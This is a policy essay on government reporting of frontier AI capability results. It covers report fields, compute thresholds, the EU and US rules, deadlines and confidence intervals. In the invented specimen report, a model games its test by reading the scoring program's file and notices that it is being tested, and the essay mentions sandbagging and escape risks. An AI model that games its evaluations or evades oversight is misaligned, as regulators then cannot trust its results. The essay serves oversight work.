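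A model's weights are the numbers it learned in training, and anyone with a copy of them can run the model without the developer's filters. If the weights are poorly protected, the government should plan around the results of tests run without safeguards. Kolt and colleagues suggest reporting encryption, access controls, staff screening and any breaches. A short description of the security measures and the date of the last outside audit would usually be enough, because a detailed one would help a thief.

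The report should give the release date as a range, with separate dates for partners, the public and any open-weight release. The developer should send a correction if any of these dates change. For the next model, Kolt and colleagues propose telling governments about current and upcoming training runs, including the computing power and training methods. Work on a successor can begin before the current model is released. OpenAI restarted a large training run for future versions of Astra on 28 August, six days before it released GPT-6 Astra.

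Evaluators sometimes also judge how risky a model's successors are likely to be, which is useful. For example, METR concluded that small further improvements on models like GPT-5 were unlikely to create risks from automated AI research or from models copying themselves and escaping control. It later tested GPT-5.1-Codex-Max and found that it was a low-risk improvement of this kind.

But forecasts can be badly wrong. Engadget reports that AISI had predicted no model released in 2026 would solve Zero Energy, but one did. Developers should therefore separate what they know about the next training run from what they expect it to produce, and give a probability for each expectation.

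### How other lists compare

McKernon, Glasser and colleagues (2024), in *AI Model Registries*, propose a national database in which developers would register frontier models before deployment. Their summary lists eleven kinds of information:

- the developer's basic details
- whether the model is open-source
- its size
- its training compute
- its training data
- its architecture
- the hardware used to develop it
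- its security
- evaluation methods and results
- its functions
- monitoring after deployment

This overlaps with the fields above on evaluations, security and, in part, access. The registry would collect much more about how the developer built the model, but its summary list has no entry for a planned release date or the next model. This makes sense because a registry mainly helps a government know which models exist, who is responsible for them and which rules apply. An official deciding whether to warn hospitals this week has little use for a model's architecture. Training compute is more useful because it helps forecast what comes next. Where a registry exists, a report could simply give the model's entry number.

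Bowen and colleagues ask for less. They want reports to include evaluation results without safeguards, refusal rates, and how well the safeguards withstand attack, with enough detail on the methods to interpret these findings. A government could use this information to judge how dangerous a model is, but not how much time there is to prepare.

Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework, as revised in 2025, is closer to Bowen and colleagues than to the registry. It says Google may give authorities information about the model's relevant characteristics, the design and results of evaluations, and plans for reducing the risk. These plans are a useful addition and could go in the safeguards field. But Google commits only to "aim" to share information, and only when a model has reached a critical capability level and poses an unmitigated and material risk to public safety. Google might therefore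 never report a dangerous model with good safeguards, even though the government would want to know about it in case someone stole the weights.

### What to leave out or send separately

A report has to show that a model can do something dangerous without explaining how to do it. If a model finds previously unknown software flaws, the report can give their number and severity, the type of product affected, and whether the developer has told the maintainers. Working exploits (code that takes advantage of a flaw) should go to the maintainers, who need the details to fix the flaws.

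For biology, the report can say which stage of the work the model helped with and how much better people did with it. It should leave out laboratory protocols, genetic sequences and the model's best answers. For example, Kolt and colleagues suggest reporting whether a model can identify the most hazardous and accessible biological agents. If it can, saying so and giving the success rate is enough. Naming the agents would only make the report more dangerous.

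Descriptions of methods can be sensitive too. AISI has tested whether coding agents can recreate published biological AI tools from limited information. If they can, a detailed account of how a tester adapted a model for biology might help someone repeat the work.

But officials cannot check a claim without evidence. The best compromise is probably a main report that many officials can read and a sealed annex for the few who need to verify the result. Kolt and colleagues use the term "differential disclosure" for a similar idea, in which developers could give information about dangerous abilities to only some agencies. The annex could hold transcripts and test questions, while the developer keeps the most dangerous material. Even harmless test questions belong in the annex, because a model that has seen them in training may get a misleadingly high score.

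Developers can include commercial secrets more freely in a report to a government than in one that competitors will see, though how freely also depends on how well the law protects those secrets.

### A specimen report

Example Labs, its model Dunlin 4 and all the figures below are invented. An official who received this report would have eight weeks before the public release to warn organisations about attackers who are already inside their networks. The report would not justify claiming that Dunlin 4 can break into a network from outside.

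| Field | Entry in the invented report, dated 15 March 2027 |
|---|---|
| Model version and stage | Dunlin 4, checkpoint of 2 March 2027. Main training is complete; safety training continues. |
| Threat tested | An attacker with one ordinary employee's login tries to take over a company network. Not tested: breaking in from outside, or evading a security team. |
| Test design and human baseline | Simulated network of 40 machines with no planted route, automated defences on, no human defenders, internet off. Two professional testers needed 31 and 44 hours. |
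| Elicitation effort | 20 attempts, each with standard hacking tools and up to 100 million tokens. Testers spent two weeks improving the prompts. Success was still rising at the token limit. Median cost of a successful attempt: $210. |
| Results with uncertainty | Without safeguards: 7 of 20 takeovers (95% interval 15–59%). Dunlin 3, under the same conditions: 1 of 20 (0–25%). |
| Results with safeguards | 0 of 20 (0–17%). An outside team found a jailbreak after 60 hours; with it, the model succeeded in 4 of 20 (6–44%). Example Labs is retraining the filter and will repeat the test by 5 April. |
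| Known flaws | In the test without safeguards, the model reached the goal twice more by reading a file that belonged to the scoring program. Counting these as successes gives 9 of 20 (23–68%). In 11 attempts its reasoning mentioned that the network might be a test. No check for deliberate underperformance. |
| Who has access | 300 employees, with safeguards on; 12 testers, with safeguards off. No outside customers. |
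| Security of the model's weights | Encrypted storage; copying requires approval from two people. Last outside audit: December 2026. No known theft. |
| Planned release date | Selected partners: 12 April. Public: 10 May at the earliest. No open-weight release planned. |
| Expected capability of the next model | Known: a run with three times the training compute began in February, and the first usable checkpoint is due in June. Forecast: 70% chance that it succeeds in more than half of attempts at this test. |
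| Sent separately | Sealed annex: full transcripts and test instructions. The model found two unknown flaws in network software; Example Labs told the maintainers on 4 March and has not attached the exploits. |

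## Which models are covered and how often their developers report

A government that wants reports like the one from Example Labs has to decide which developers must report and when. These are separate decisions, because a rule can cover the right developers and still let them submit test results after the public has the model. But they are easy to merge. In the European Union, for example, the same amount of training compute both brings a model under the strictest rules and gives its developer two weeks to notify the authorities.

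### Four ways to choose the developers

Most rules so far start from training compute, the number of arithmetic operations used to train a model, usually written in FLOP. Developers know this number early because training a large model takes a lot of planning and they set aside the computing power in advance, as explained in the AI Act passage reproduced in Mishcon de Reya's *Recital 112*. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) add that compute combines a model's size and the amount of training data in one number that developers can estimate fairly easily.

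The Commission normally treats a model that generates language as general-purpose if its training took more than 10^23 FLOP, but it acknowledges that compute is an "imperfect proxy" for what a model can do. For example, a model trained with ten times that much compute might only be able to transcribe speech.

A rule based on demonstrated capability is closer to what a government cares about. But someone has to test a model before anyone knows whether the rule covers it, and a developer that tests carelessly may avoid coverage. The threshold under Executive Order 14409 is also classified, so a company cannot determine on its own whether it has a covered frontier model.

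A revenue threshold is easy to check and spares small companies. California's SB 53 imposes its heavier duties only on developers that have trained a model with more than 10^26 operations and, together with their affiliates, had revenue above $500 million in the previous year. Revenue would be a poor test by itself, because a well-funded start-up can train a frontier model before it sells much.

Registration mainly helps officials see which developers have not reported, since they can check reports against a list of models like the one McKernon and colleagues propose. A law still has to specify who must register, so registration does not settle who is covered.

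The best arrangement is probably to use training compute as a first filter and let an agency add models that turn out to be dangerous despite being trained with modest compute. The EU does roughly this. The United States planned to rely mainly on compute.

### The American rule that never took effect

President Biden's Executive Order 14110 directed the Commerce Department to require reports from companies that were developing, or had shown that they intended to develop, "dual-use foundation models". These were large models with many uses that could perform well at tasks posing a serious risk to security or public health. A model still counted if it had safeguards, such as training to refuse those tasks.

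The order's text in the Federal Register (2023) lists what companies had to report "on an ongoing basis":

- current and planned training, and how they protected it against sophisticated attackers
- who owned and held the model weights, and how they protected those
- the results of red-team tests (structured attempts to find a system's flaws), and what they had done to make the model safer

Until NIST issued guidance on testing, the third item had to include any red-team results on biological weapons, software vulnerabilities, the use of software to influence events, and a model's ability to copy itself.

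Until the Commerce Department defined the technical conditions for reporting, the duty applied to any model trained with more than 10^26 operations, or more than 10^23 if it was trained mainly on biological sequence data. Some specialised biology models are dangerous for reasons that have little to do with size. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, warns that people could use them to design new pathogens or toxins, or to alter a genetic sequence so that screening misses it. The lower threshold applied only if the training data was "primarily" biological, so a general model trained on a lot of biology data was covered only above 10^26.

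Owners of large computing clusters also had to report the location and total computing power of any cluster with a theoretical maximum of at least 10^20 operations per second. A cluster at that threshold, running at full speed, would perform 10^26 operations in just under 12 days. Officials could use these reports to check the others, for example by questioning a company that owned such a cluster but declared no large training runs.

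The department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) sent companies a mandatory survey in January 2024. In September it proposed a permanent system in the Federal Register (2024). A company would email BIS every quarter if it was conducting a training run of more than 10^26 operations or planned to start one within six months. Notices would be due on 15 January, 15 April, 15 July and 15 October, so an April notice would list plans up to mid-October.

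The notice would contain no test results. BIS would reply with questions on the same subjects as the order, including red-team results, and the company would have 30 days to answer. It would then have 14 days to complete an incomplete answer and 7 to clarify an unclear one. A company with nothing more to declare would have to confirm this for seven quarters in a row, so that officials could tell it hadn't just forgotten to report. BIS left the biological models to a separate survey.

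BIS estimated that between zero and 15 companies exceeded its thresholds for models and computing clusters, and that reporting would take 5,000 hours a year in total. Split among 15 companies, that is about two months' work for one person at each, a small expense compared with the cost of a 10^26-operation training run.

The proposal's wording left it unclear whether a developer had to add together the operations used in different stages of training. The order counted the operations used to train a model, whereas BIS counted those in a "training run", a term that covered both initial training and later fine-tuning. A developer that used 8×10^25 operations for initial training and 4×10^25 for later training would be over the threshold if the stages were added together, but under it if they were counted separately.

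Its stated purpose might also have worried companies, which could reasonably have wondered whether the government would use their reports to assess safety or to plan purchases. The order relied on the Defense Production Act, which lets the president collect information about whether industry can supply the national defence, so BIS argued that it needed the reports partly to decide whether to stimulate the development of models for military products.

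The rule was still a proposal when President Trump rescinded the order in January 2025, so it never took effect.

### The European rule

The EU's AI Act puts the strictest duties on general-purpose models with "systemic risk". According to the European Commission's *Article 51*, a model belongs to this class if it has "high impact capabilities", and it is presumed to have them if it was trained with more than 10^25 FLOP. The count is cumulative, which avoids the doubt in the American rules about whether to add separate training runs together.

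A developer must notify the Commission without delay, and at most two weeks after its model crosses the threshold or the developer learns that it will. The European Commission's *Article 52* also lets the developer argue that its model is an exception that poses no systemic risk. The notice must include the compute estimate and the method behind it, according to PPC Land's *Commission releases AI Act guidelines and Meta won't sign code of practice*.

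The European Commission can also designate a model below the compute threshold. Its criteria include capability tests, the number of users and the model's access to tools, according to its answers to developers' questions.

Reporting rules are harder to apply to people who modify someone else's model. Slaughter and May's *Long-awaited GPAI guidelines published ahead of 2 August deadline* explains that a modifier normally takes on a provider's duties only if the modification uses more than a third of the original training compute. Removing the safeguards from an open-weight model takes far less compute than that.

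The July 2026 amendment of the AI Act postponed several other deadlines but did not change these duties, according to the National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026). Since 2 August, the Commission has also been able to fine developers that breach these duties (Stan, *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*, 2026).

The two-week notice tells the Commission that a model exists or is coming. The test results arrive separately, in a Model Report under the EU's Code of Practice. Signing the Code is voluntary, but a developer that does not sign has to demonstrate compliance in some other way, according to the European Commission's *General FAQ*. Samwald, Bengio and colleagues (2025), in *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models*, ask for the following, among other things:

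- a description of the model, its versions and its uses, including any use in developing or testing other models
- the reasons for considering its risks acceptable, and the conditions under which those reasons would no longer hold
- all test results that matter for understanding the risks, with the elicitation, scoring and any human baselines
- at least five random samples of the model's inputs and outputs from each relevant test
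- the safeguards and their limitations, and the security measures
- any available reports from independent evaluators
- plans for developing the model over the next six months, and how later models may differ

This is close to what an official needs. The random samples are particularly useful because they let the reader judge a test without relying on examples the developer picked. Small and medium-sized companies may give less detail.

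The timing is less satisfactory, because the AI Office, the Commission's body for supervising these models, may receive the detailed test results up to three weeks after customers receive the model. Developers must normally give the office access to the report by the time they place the model on the market. But if the office thinks a developer is acting in good faith, the developer can send the full report up to 15 business days late. It must still send an interim report without delay, but this only has to contain the reasons for accepting the risks and any material changes to the wider risk landscape.

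Developers must update the report if their reasons for accepting the risks no longer hold, for instance after a serious incident or when the model gains new tools. If they deliberately change a model, they must finish the update before releasing the change. They must also write a new report on their most capable models at least every six months, unless the model has not changed, a more capable one is due in less than a month, or the model meets the Code's test for being similarly safe to an earlier one. The AI Office gets access to each update within five business days of its confirmation.

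### Working out the compute

For a standard language model, a simple formula gives a good estimate:

training compute ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

Parameters are the numbers that training adjusts. Processing one token takes about two operations per parameter, a multiplication and an addition, and working out how to adjust the parameters takes about four more. Here are three invented models, each trained on 2×10^13 tokens (20 trillion):

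| Parameters | Training compute (FLOP) | Above the EU's 10^25? | Above the US order's 10^26? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7×10^10 | 8.4×10^24 | No | No |
| 3×10^11 | 3.6×10^25 | Yes | No |
| 10^12 | 1.2×10^26 | Yes | Yes |

With this much data, a model crosses the European line at about 83 billion parameters and the American one at about 830 billion.

Some models use only some of their parameters for each token, and for these the formula should include only the active parameters. If the largest model in the table used a tenth of its parameters for each token, its training compute would fall to 1.2×10^25, barely above the European threshold.

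An official can check such an estimate against the hardware. A cluster running at 40% of its maximum speed of 10^20 operations per second would take about 35 days to train the largest model. If the developer says the cluster was busy for a year, either the estimate is wrong or the official has another model to ask about. The European Commission's guidelines include both an architecture-based and a hardware-based method.

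### How a fixed line ages

Developers keep finding ways to get the same ability from less training computation. If efficiency improves threefold a year, an ability that once took 10^26 operations takes about 1.1×10^25 two years later (10^26 divided by 3²). About a month after that, the computation required falls below the European threshold of 10^25 operations too.

Threefold a year is a reasonable but uncertain central figure. Researchers at Epoch AI and their colleagues estimated in 2024 that the compute needed for a given level of language-model performance had halved about every eight months, with a range of 5 to 14 months. The central estimate is slightly less than threefold a year. After two years, a model equivalent to the 10^26 one could therefore need from about 3.6×10^24 to 3×10^25 operations. The researchers measured how well models predict text, so their estimate is only a rough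 guide to progress in hacking or biology.

Better chips, by contrast, make each operation cheaper without changing how many a model needs, so more companies can afford to cross the threshold. BIS expected the number of companies under its rule to grow for this sort of reason. Over time, a fixed threshold misses more small models with dangerous abilities and covers more large ones that are no longer remarkable.

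Lowering the threshold keeps the same abilities covered but brings in many more developers, while raising it keeps the list short but no longer covers some abilities that were recently alarming. BIS thought that updating its threshold might limit how many extra companies had to report, which suggests raising it. The AI Act requires the Commission to amend its threshold when necessary to "reflect the state of the art", which the Commission could cite as a reason to move it either way. The threshold was still 10^25 in the text of 27 July 2026.

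Training compute also excludes the computing power a model uses after training. In McFadyen and colleagues' tests, models' cyber scores rose with larger token budgets, so a model below the compute threshold could become more dangerous just because its users can pay for longer runs.

Designating a small, dangerous model is better than lowering the threshold for everyone, because designation can cover that model without including dozens of harmless ones. But it only works if the agency finds out about the model. Testing open-weight models, as UK AISI does, is a good way to find dangerous ones, since the agency can download them without anyone's permission.

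### Reporting by the calendar or before release

OpenAI's Astra is a useful test of both timetables. The company gave its cyber warning on 7 August 2026 and released the model on 3 September. If the Commerce proposal had been in force and training Astra had taken more than 10^26 operations, OpenAI would have sent notices on 15 July and 15 October. If it was still answering questions about the July notice when it got the worrying result, it might have told BIS in August. Otherwise, it might not have reported the result until it answered the October questions, due around mid-November, more than two months after release.

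Under the EU's Code, a signatory that placed the model on the European market on 3 September would have had to submit its Model Report that day, or by 24 September with the longest permitted delay. Neither deadline would have required the 27 days' notice that OpenAI gave voluntarily.

Reports on a fixed schedule are better for telling officials what developers plan to do. Under the Commerce proposal, officials would have learned about some training runs up to six months before they began, while there was still time to build a new test or hire a specialist. A fixed schedule also leaves less to the developer's judgement, because the company does not have to decide whether its news is important enough to report.

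The weakness of fixed reporting dates is that models change between them. UK AISI estimated in February 2026 that the length of cyber tasks models can complete doubles every 4.7 months. At that rate, it grows by more than half in three months and about 2.4-fold in six. A six-monthly report is therefore a poor way to track the most capable models, though it may be adequate for a product that has barely changed.

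A report before release describes roughly the model that people will use, and it comes when a warning is most valuable. But if the report is due on release day, officials have no time to act before the public gets the model. A deadline 30 days before release would be much more useful. Developers might still be changing the model at that point, but they could send a correction if the results change. Waiting would also delay people who would use the model to fix vulnerable software. That is a real drawback, though the rule could still let developers give trusted defenders access in the meantime.

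### Models that stay inside the company

A reporting rule that takes effect only when a model is released can miss a model that only the developer's staff use. Such a model can still be stolen, or misbehave while working on the company's own systems. The developer may use it for months before releasing it.

European law is unclear about unreleased models. The AI Act does not cover models used only for research, development or prototyping before they reach the market, as IAPP's *Top 10 operational impacts of the EU AI Act* explains. However, the European Commission's FAQ counts a model as on the market if a company uses it internally for something essential to a service for others, or in a way that affects people's rights in the EU. The Commission's *General Purpose AI Models in the AI Act* (2024) describes an exception for purely internal processes that does not extend to models with systemic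 risk.

A frontier model used to help run a developer's public service therefore seems to be covered. One used only to help researchers build its successor could plausibly count as research and not be covered until its own release. The Model Report must then describe how the developer has used the model to develop other models, but that use may already be months old.

The Commerce proposal was better in this respect because the training run triggered reporting, whether or not the model ever went on sale. But it set no separate deadline for reporting when a model went from a few testers to thousands of employees. A developer could have started using a model widely the day after a quarterly notice.

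A better rule would treat a model's first use outside the testing team as a kind of release and require test results before then. Developers produce many checkpoints, so a full report on each would be excessive. They could send a full report on the first checkpoint that goes into wide internal use and a short update when a later one does substantially better. A quarterly list of the models in internal use would help officials notice any that the developer had not reported.

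Even this would not help with a dangerous result that a developer finds the day after it reports. To hear about such a result promptly, a government needs a rule requiring developers to report it when they find it.

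## How a test result becomes reportable

A rule that makes developers report a dangerous finding when they find it is a capability trigger. It needs five parts:

1. the ability measured, such as taking over a company network without human help
2. the threshold, which is how much of that ability counts, such as solving half of a set of tasks
3. the confidence required, which can be anything from "we cannot rule it out" to "we are nearly certain"
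4. the deadline, including the event that starts the clock
5. who decides that a model has met the threshold

If a rule leaves out one of these, developers will decide it themselves. A company that must report "dangerous cyber capabilities promptly" could choose a very hard test, wait for proof and then take a month to write it up, without clearly breaking the rule. This is less of a problem for compute thresholds, because a developer can calculate its training compute with a formula.

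### The trigger in Executive Order 14409

Section 3 of Executive Order 14409 is the closest thing to a capability trigger in American policy. The text in the Federal Register specifies some of the five parts but not others.

The only ability that counts is "advanced cyber capabilities", so a model that could help someone make a biological virus but was bad at hacking would not qualify. MeriTalk's *Gottheimer Pushes Mandatory AI Reviews, CISA Resources* reports that the American AI Security Act, a bill two members of the House of Representatives introduced on 10 November, would make the review compulsory and also cover help with chemical, biological and radiological weapons.

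Even within computer security, a benchmark can miss an important finding. The Paypers' *ONCD, NSA, and CISA flag SI risks to cryptography* reports a 2 December announcement by three US agencies that AI developers had recently disclosed discoveries affecting the security of some cryptography now in use. The agencies examined the discoveries with the companies and concluded that they posed no immediate and widespread threat. Mathematical discoveries like these might never show up in a hacking score. A good trigger would therefore also cover any finding serious enough to change a government's advice to the owners of important systems.

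The order gave the Treasury, the NSA and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) 60 days to develop a classified benchmarking process and determine the level at which a model becomes a "covered frontier model". That threshold is secret, and the Congressional Research Service points out that the order itself does not define the term.

The order does not mention confidence. It does not specify how many attempts a model gets, or what happens if it scores close to the threshold.

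Developers may give the government access for "up to 30 days" before they release the model to other trusted partners. An earlier draft had 90 days, according to Tom's Hardware's *Trump signs AI executive order seeking 30-day government access to frontier models*. Thirty days is a maximum, so a developer that offered two days would comply with the order. The timing depends on the planned release rather than the test result. A developer that got an alarming result in March and planned a September release could ask the government about the model immediately, but the order doesn't call for it to do so before August.

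The director of the NSA makes the decision and must consult several other officials. The order is less clear about what the director decides. It tells agencies to "determine the threshold" and then gives "such a determination" to the director. Read strictly, this means the director sets the threshold but does not judge particular models. Hickok (2026), in *Transparency and Accountability Gaps in Trump's New AI Executive Order*, takes it to include the final decision on each model, as do most other commentators. If the strict reading is right, the order does not name anyone to apply the threshold.

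People also disagree about how voluntary the arrangement is. Christopher Koopman, who runs the Abundance Institute, a technology policy group, argued that a developer that declines to hand over a model can still be given the label, because the NSA decides that "through a classified benchmark you can’t see or contest" (quoted in Breaking Defense, 2026). That is true of a model on public sale, which the NSA can buy access to. But the NSA can hardly test an unreleased model without the developer's help, and early warning matters most for unreleased models.

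Under the order, developers are asked to provide the model but not their own test results, so a company could participate fully without disclosing what it had found. The Congressional Research Service expects that participants may face questions about their red-team results, but the order has no list of questions like the one in the Commerce Department's abandoned proposal.

### After the August deadline

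The agencies had until 1 August to finish the framework. On 3 August a White House official confirmed that it was final but gave no details, according to CBS News' *Trump administration finalizes AI framework, official says*. Several large technology companies went to Washington the next day to go through the text, and *Baffling* (Forlini, 2026) reported that the White House had no plans to publish it.

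Some of the framework's contents leaked. Fortune's *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren't happy* (2026) describes reports that the framework covers only models that are closed-source, have state-of-the-art capabilities and present a national security risk. A person familiar with the briefing told Fortune that officials had not clearly defined "state-of-the-art" or "national-security risk". If the reports are accurate, companies that have read the framework may still not know which models it covers.

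The closed-source condition would exclude open-weight models. The Daily Signal's *SCOOP* (2026) reported on 5 August that the administration was considering extending the framework to them.

Officials also reportedly told companies to submit models as close to launch as possible rather than early checkpoints. The government therefore tests nearly the same model that customers will get, but it learns the results late, when the developer has already set its launch plans and defenders have at most a few weeks to prepare.

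Protect Democracy, a nonprofit, requested the framework under the Freedom of Information Act in August and sued on 1 September, according to Allen (2026) in *Uncovering the Trump administration's secret rules for AI model release*. Marcus (2026) reports in *Secret US AI evaluation framework has been partly revealed* that officials blacked out nearly everything in the first release of 132 pages. On 30 October the government refused to release any of another 30 records, despite an agreement it had reached with the group in September, according to The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework*.

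The government had to list the records it was withholding. According to Bot Mutiny's *White House Withholds All 30 AI Framework Records* (2026), the list includes a seven-page document titled "Voluntary AI Framework for Covered Models", dated 31 July, and 28 messages telling AI labs which trusted partners the government had cleared for early access to a covered model. The earliest message is from 25 June, five weeks before the date on the framework. Officials therefore seem to have treated at least one model as covered before they finished writing the rules, unless they applied the label later, when they compiled the list.

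The threshold may matter less than the order suggests. The NSA's deputy director said in August that the agency wanted access to "all" AI models (DiMolfetta, 2026, *NSA wants access to ‘all’ AI models, top official says*). A senior official later told Politico that US policy was to review every new frontier model before it was shared more widely, according to enikos.gr's *Ο Λευκός Οίκος ζήτησε από τις OpenAI και Anthropic να μην διαθέσουν*. If the largest developers submit every major model anyway, the classified threshold mostly affects companies that have not been invited to submit theirs.

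### Secret and published thresholds

There are good reasons to keep a cyber benchmark secret. Hickok, who criticizes the order, acknowledges that classifying the benchmark stops adversaries from working out which exploits the government can detect. Secrecy also keeps the tasks out of training data and stops a developer that wants to avoid the label from training its model to fail them.

These reasons apply to the tasks but are much weaker for the rest of the trigger. An attacker learns almost nothing from reading that a model becomes reportable when it can take over a defended network in half of its attempts, or that the developer then has three days to tell the government. In The Daily Signal, Neil Chilson, the Abundance Institute's head of AI policy, accepted that there might be good reasons to classify the benchmark but said "there is no good reason to hide how the program works."

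The White House disagrees. A spokesperson said that information being unclassified was no reason to "broadcast" it to everyone, according to TechRadar's *Federal agencies sued amid allegations Trump admin could be using AI framework*. In its October letter, the government went further and claimed a national security exemption for the seven-page framework, Bot Mutiny reports. That claim is hard to judge without seeing the document. The framework may quote parts of the benchmark, for example, but the government could black out those quotations and release the rest.

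Developers cannot apply a secret threshold, which is its biggest problem for reporting. They have to ask the government about each model or guess. Large companies with regular contacts in Washington can ask easily, but a small company whose model is unexpectedly good at hacking may not realise that it should ask. Stan (2026) notes in *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage* that open-source developers were largely left out of the framework's preview.

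A secret threshold also makes it hard to tell whether the government treats companies equally. Hickok writes that the order requires no unclassified summary for Congress and gives no role to its auditors at the Government Accountability Office. CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* adds that neither the companies nor the administration has to release the results of a review, or even say that one took place. If the NSA labelled one company's model but not a competitor's similar model, probably nobody outside the process could show that it had.

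In October 2026, the Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* criticised the order for having the NSA director both set the standard and decide which models meet it. It argues that this arrangement is less credible because no outside experts can catch mistakes. It proposes that the Defense Department appoint federally funded research centres, such as MIT Lincoln Laboratory or Carnegie Mellon's Software Engineering Institute, as independent assessors. These centres already have secure facilities and staff who can handle classified work, and they take no money from AI developers. The agencies would still make the final decision.

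Under the proposal, an assessor could catch technical errors, such as a broken task, a scoring program that accepts wrong answers, or a threshold too high for any existing model to reach. Even very capable testers make such mistakes, as AISI's Zero Energy test showed.

Review by the research centres would help less with favouritism or pressure. The centres depend on government contracts, many of them with the Defense Department, which includes the NSA. They would be independent of the developers but not of the agency whose work they were checking. An assessor that also reported to Congress would be better protected. The review would also take time, and the whole window is at most 30 days. To shorten it, the centres could check the benchmark in advance and then review only a sample of the individual decisions.

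The best compromise is probably to publish four of the parts in full, describe the threshold in words with a few retired tasks as examples, and keep the live tasks secret. Developers could then run similar tests and report when their results came close to the threshold. The classified benchmark would be used to check those results.

### When a report on Astra would have been due

Developers also set their own thresholds, which are usually public. OpenAI defines its "Critical" level for cyber in words and decides for itself whether a model has reached it.

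On 7 August 2026 OpenAI announced that it could not rule out that Astra had reached the Critical level. On 1 September it declared that Astra had. It released the model on 3 September. The ability, the threshold and the decider were the same on both of the earlier dates, and only OpenAI's confidence had changed. That alone would have moved the due date of a report by 25 days:

| What starts the clock | Report due the same day | Within three days | Within two weeks |
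|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI cannot rule out the Critical level | 7 August | 10 August | 21 August |
| OpenAI declares the Critical level | 1 September | 4 September | 15 September |

Even the slowest of these deadlines would have given the government 13 days before release if a finding of "cannot rule out" had triggered the report, but a three-day deadline would have fallen the day after release if the trigger had been a firm declaration. The level of confidence required to trigger a report therefore mattered more than the number of days allowed, and a legislator who set only the deadline would have left that choice to the developer.

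A deadline 30 days before release would have fallen on 4 August, three days before OpenAI's first announcement. The report due that day might have contained nothing alarming, so a pre-release deadline would not have removed the need for a capability trigger.

These dates assume that OpenAI announced each conclusion on the day it reached it, which is unlikely. The August announcement came after a few days of internal tests, so somebody at the company had seen worrying scores before then. If the reporting deadline is counted from when the leadership reaches a conclusion, a slow internal review delays the report. It would be better to count from when the evaluation team records the result, because an inspector can later check that date in the company's files.

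It is not publicly known when the government learned about Astra. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said in early September that the company had submitted the model for review and called the process "productive", according to CBS News. He may well have been describing contacts that began before 7 August.

Astra is also a favorable example for early reporting, because the suspicion turned out to be right. A fair assessment would include the models that a developer could not rule out in the first week but cleared in the third. If there were dozens of these false alarms, officials might stop reading the reports carefully. Their frequency depends on the size of the test and the exact rule, and can be calculated for a simple test.

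### How much proof to ask for

Suppose a model becomes reportable if its true success rate on a certain kind of hacking task is at least 50%. The true rate is the share of tasks the model would solve if it could attempt an endless supply of them. The developer has 40 tasks, and the model solves 16, or 40%.

The usual way to show the uncertainty is a 95% confidence interval, a range calculated by a method that captures the true rate in about 95% of tests. The Wilson method works well for small samples. With n tasks, an observed success rate p, and z = 1.96 for 95% confidence, its limits are:

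(p + z²/2n ± z × √(p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n²)) / (1 + z²/n)

For 16 out of 40 this gives 0.409 ± 0.145, or about 26% to 55%. The observed score of 40% is below the 50% threshold, but the interval includes the threshold. In the language of OpenAI's August announcement, the developer cannot rule out that the model has reached 50%.

A rule could ask for a report in three situations:

- **The interval reaches 50%.** With 40 tasks this happens at 14 or more successes, since 13 gives an upper limit of 48% and 14 gives just over 50%.
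- **The observed score reaches 50%.** This takes 20 successes.
- **The whole interval is at or above 50%.** This takes 27 successes.

The table shows how often each rule would lead to a report, depending on how good the model really is:

| True success rate | Report at 14 or more | Report at 20 or more | Report at 27 or more |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | 30% | 1% | under 0.1% |
| 40% | 79% | 13% | under 0.1% |
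| 50% | 98% | 56% | 2% |
| 60% | over 99.9% | 93% | 21% |
| 70% | over 99.9% | over 99% | 70% |

The middle rule misses a model exactly at the threshold about 44% of the time. The rule that requires proof is far worse. It would leave a model that really solves 60% of the tasks, well above the threshold, unreported about four times in five. The cautious rule misses a model at the threshold only 2% of the time, but it also flags 30% of the models whose true rate is just 30%.

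Whether false alarms are acceptable depends on what follows from a report. If a report leads only to a phone call and some further tests, a false alarm wastes a few days of work. If it delays a release, a false alarm does much more harm, and a government should ask for stronger evidence. The same threshold can therefore have a low confidence level for telling the government and a high one for anything that restricts the developer.

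Without safeguards, Example Labs' invented model, Dunlin 4, took over the test network in 7 of 20 attempts, with an interval of 15% to 59%. If the threshold were 50%, only the cautious one of the three rules would require a report.

More testing removes many false alarms. If the model solves 160 of 400 tasks, the observed rate is still 40%, but the interval shrinks to about 35% to 45%. This excludes the 50% threshold, so the developer can withdraw the alarm. With n tasks, the interval reaches 50% when the model solves at least n/2 − 0.98√n of them, which is 181 for 400 tasks. A model whose true rate is 40% would raise an alarm only about 2% of the time, compared with 79% on the 40-task version. A model whose true rate is exactly 50% would still fail to raise one only about 3% of the time.

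The cautious rule gives developers a useful incentive to test more, because a company with a small, imprecise test has to report many harmless models. A rule that demands proof would instead let a company avoid reporting by running a small test, since hardly any result from 40 tasks would be conclusive.

But building 360 new tasks takes time, and a developer should not be allowed to wait for them before reporting. It should send the report after the first 40. If later tests clear the model, the developer can send a correction, and the officials will have lost little.

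The rule also has to prevent developers from repeating a test until they get a result they like. A model exactly at the threshold scores 13 or less on about 2% of 40-task tests. If the developer ran ten tests with fresh tasks and reported only the lowest score, the chance of reporting 13 or less would be about 18%. The rule should therefore require developers to count all attempts together, including those from abandoned tests, and to report how many tests they ran.

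All these figures assume that the tasks are independent and represent the ability well, which is rarely quite true of real tasks. If ten of the 40 depend on the same technique, a model that lacks it will fail all ten, and the true uncertainty is larger than the formula suggests. Running the same 40 tasks ten times measures more precisely how the model does on those 40, but it provides little information about how the model would do on others, so it is not equivalent to running 400 different tasks. The calculated interval is therefore the narrowest an official can reasonably assume.

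### Why weak elicitation defeats any of these rules

A confidence interval allows for luck. It does not allow for a test that failed to bring out what the model can do.

If a developer tests a model with too small a token budget, adding more tasks can make the developer more confident in a figure that is too low. Suppose a model would solve 55% of the tasks with a large token budget and good tools, but only 30% with a small budget, and the developer uses the small one. On 40 tasks, the cautious rule would flag the model about 30% of the time. On 400 tasks, the developer could expect about 120 successes, far below the 181 needed to flag the model, and an interval of about 26% to 35%.

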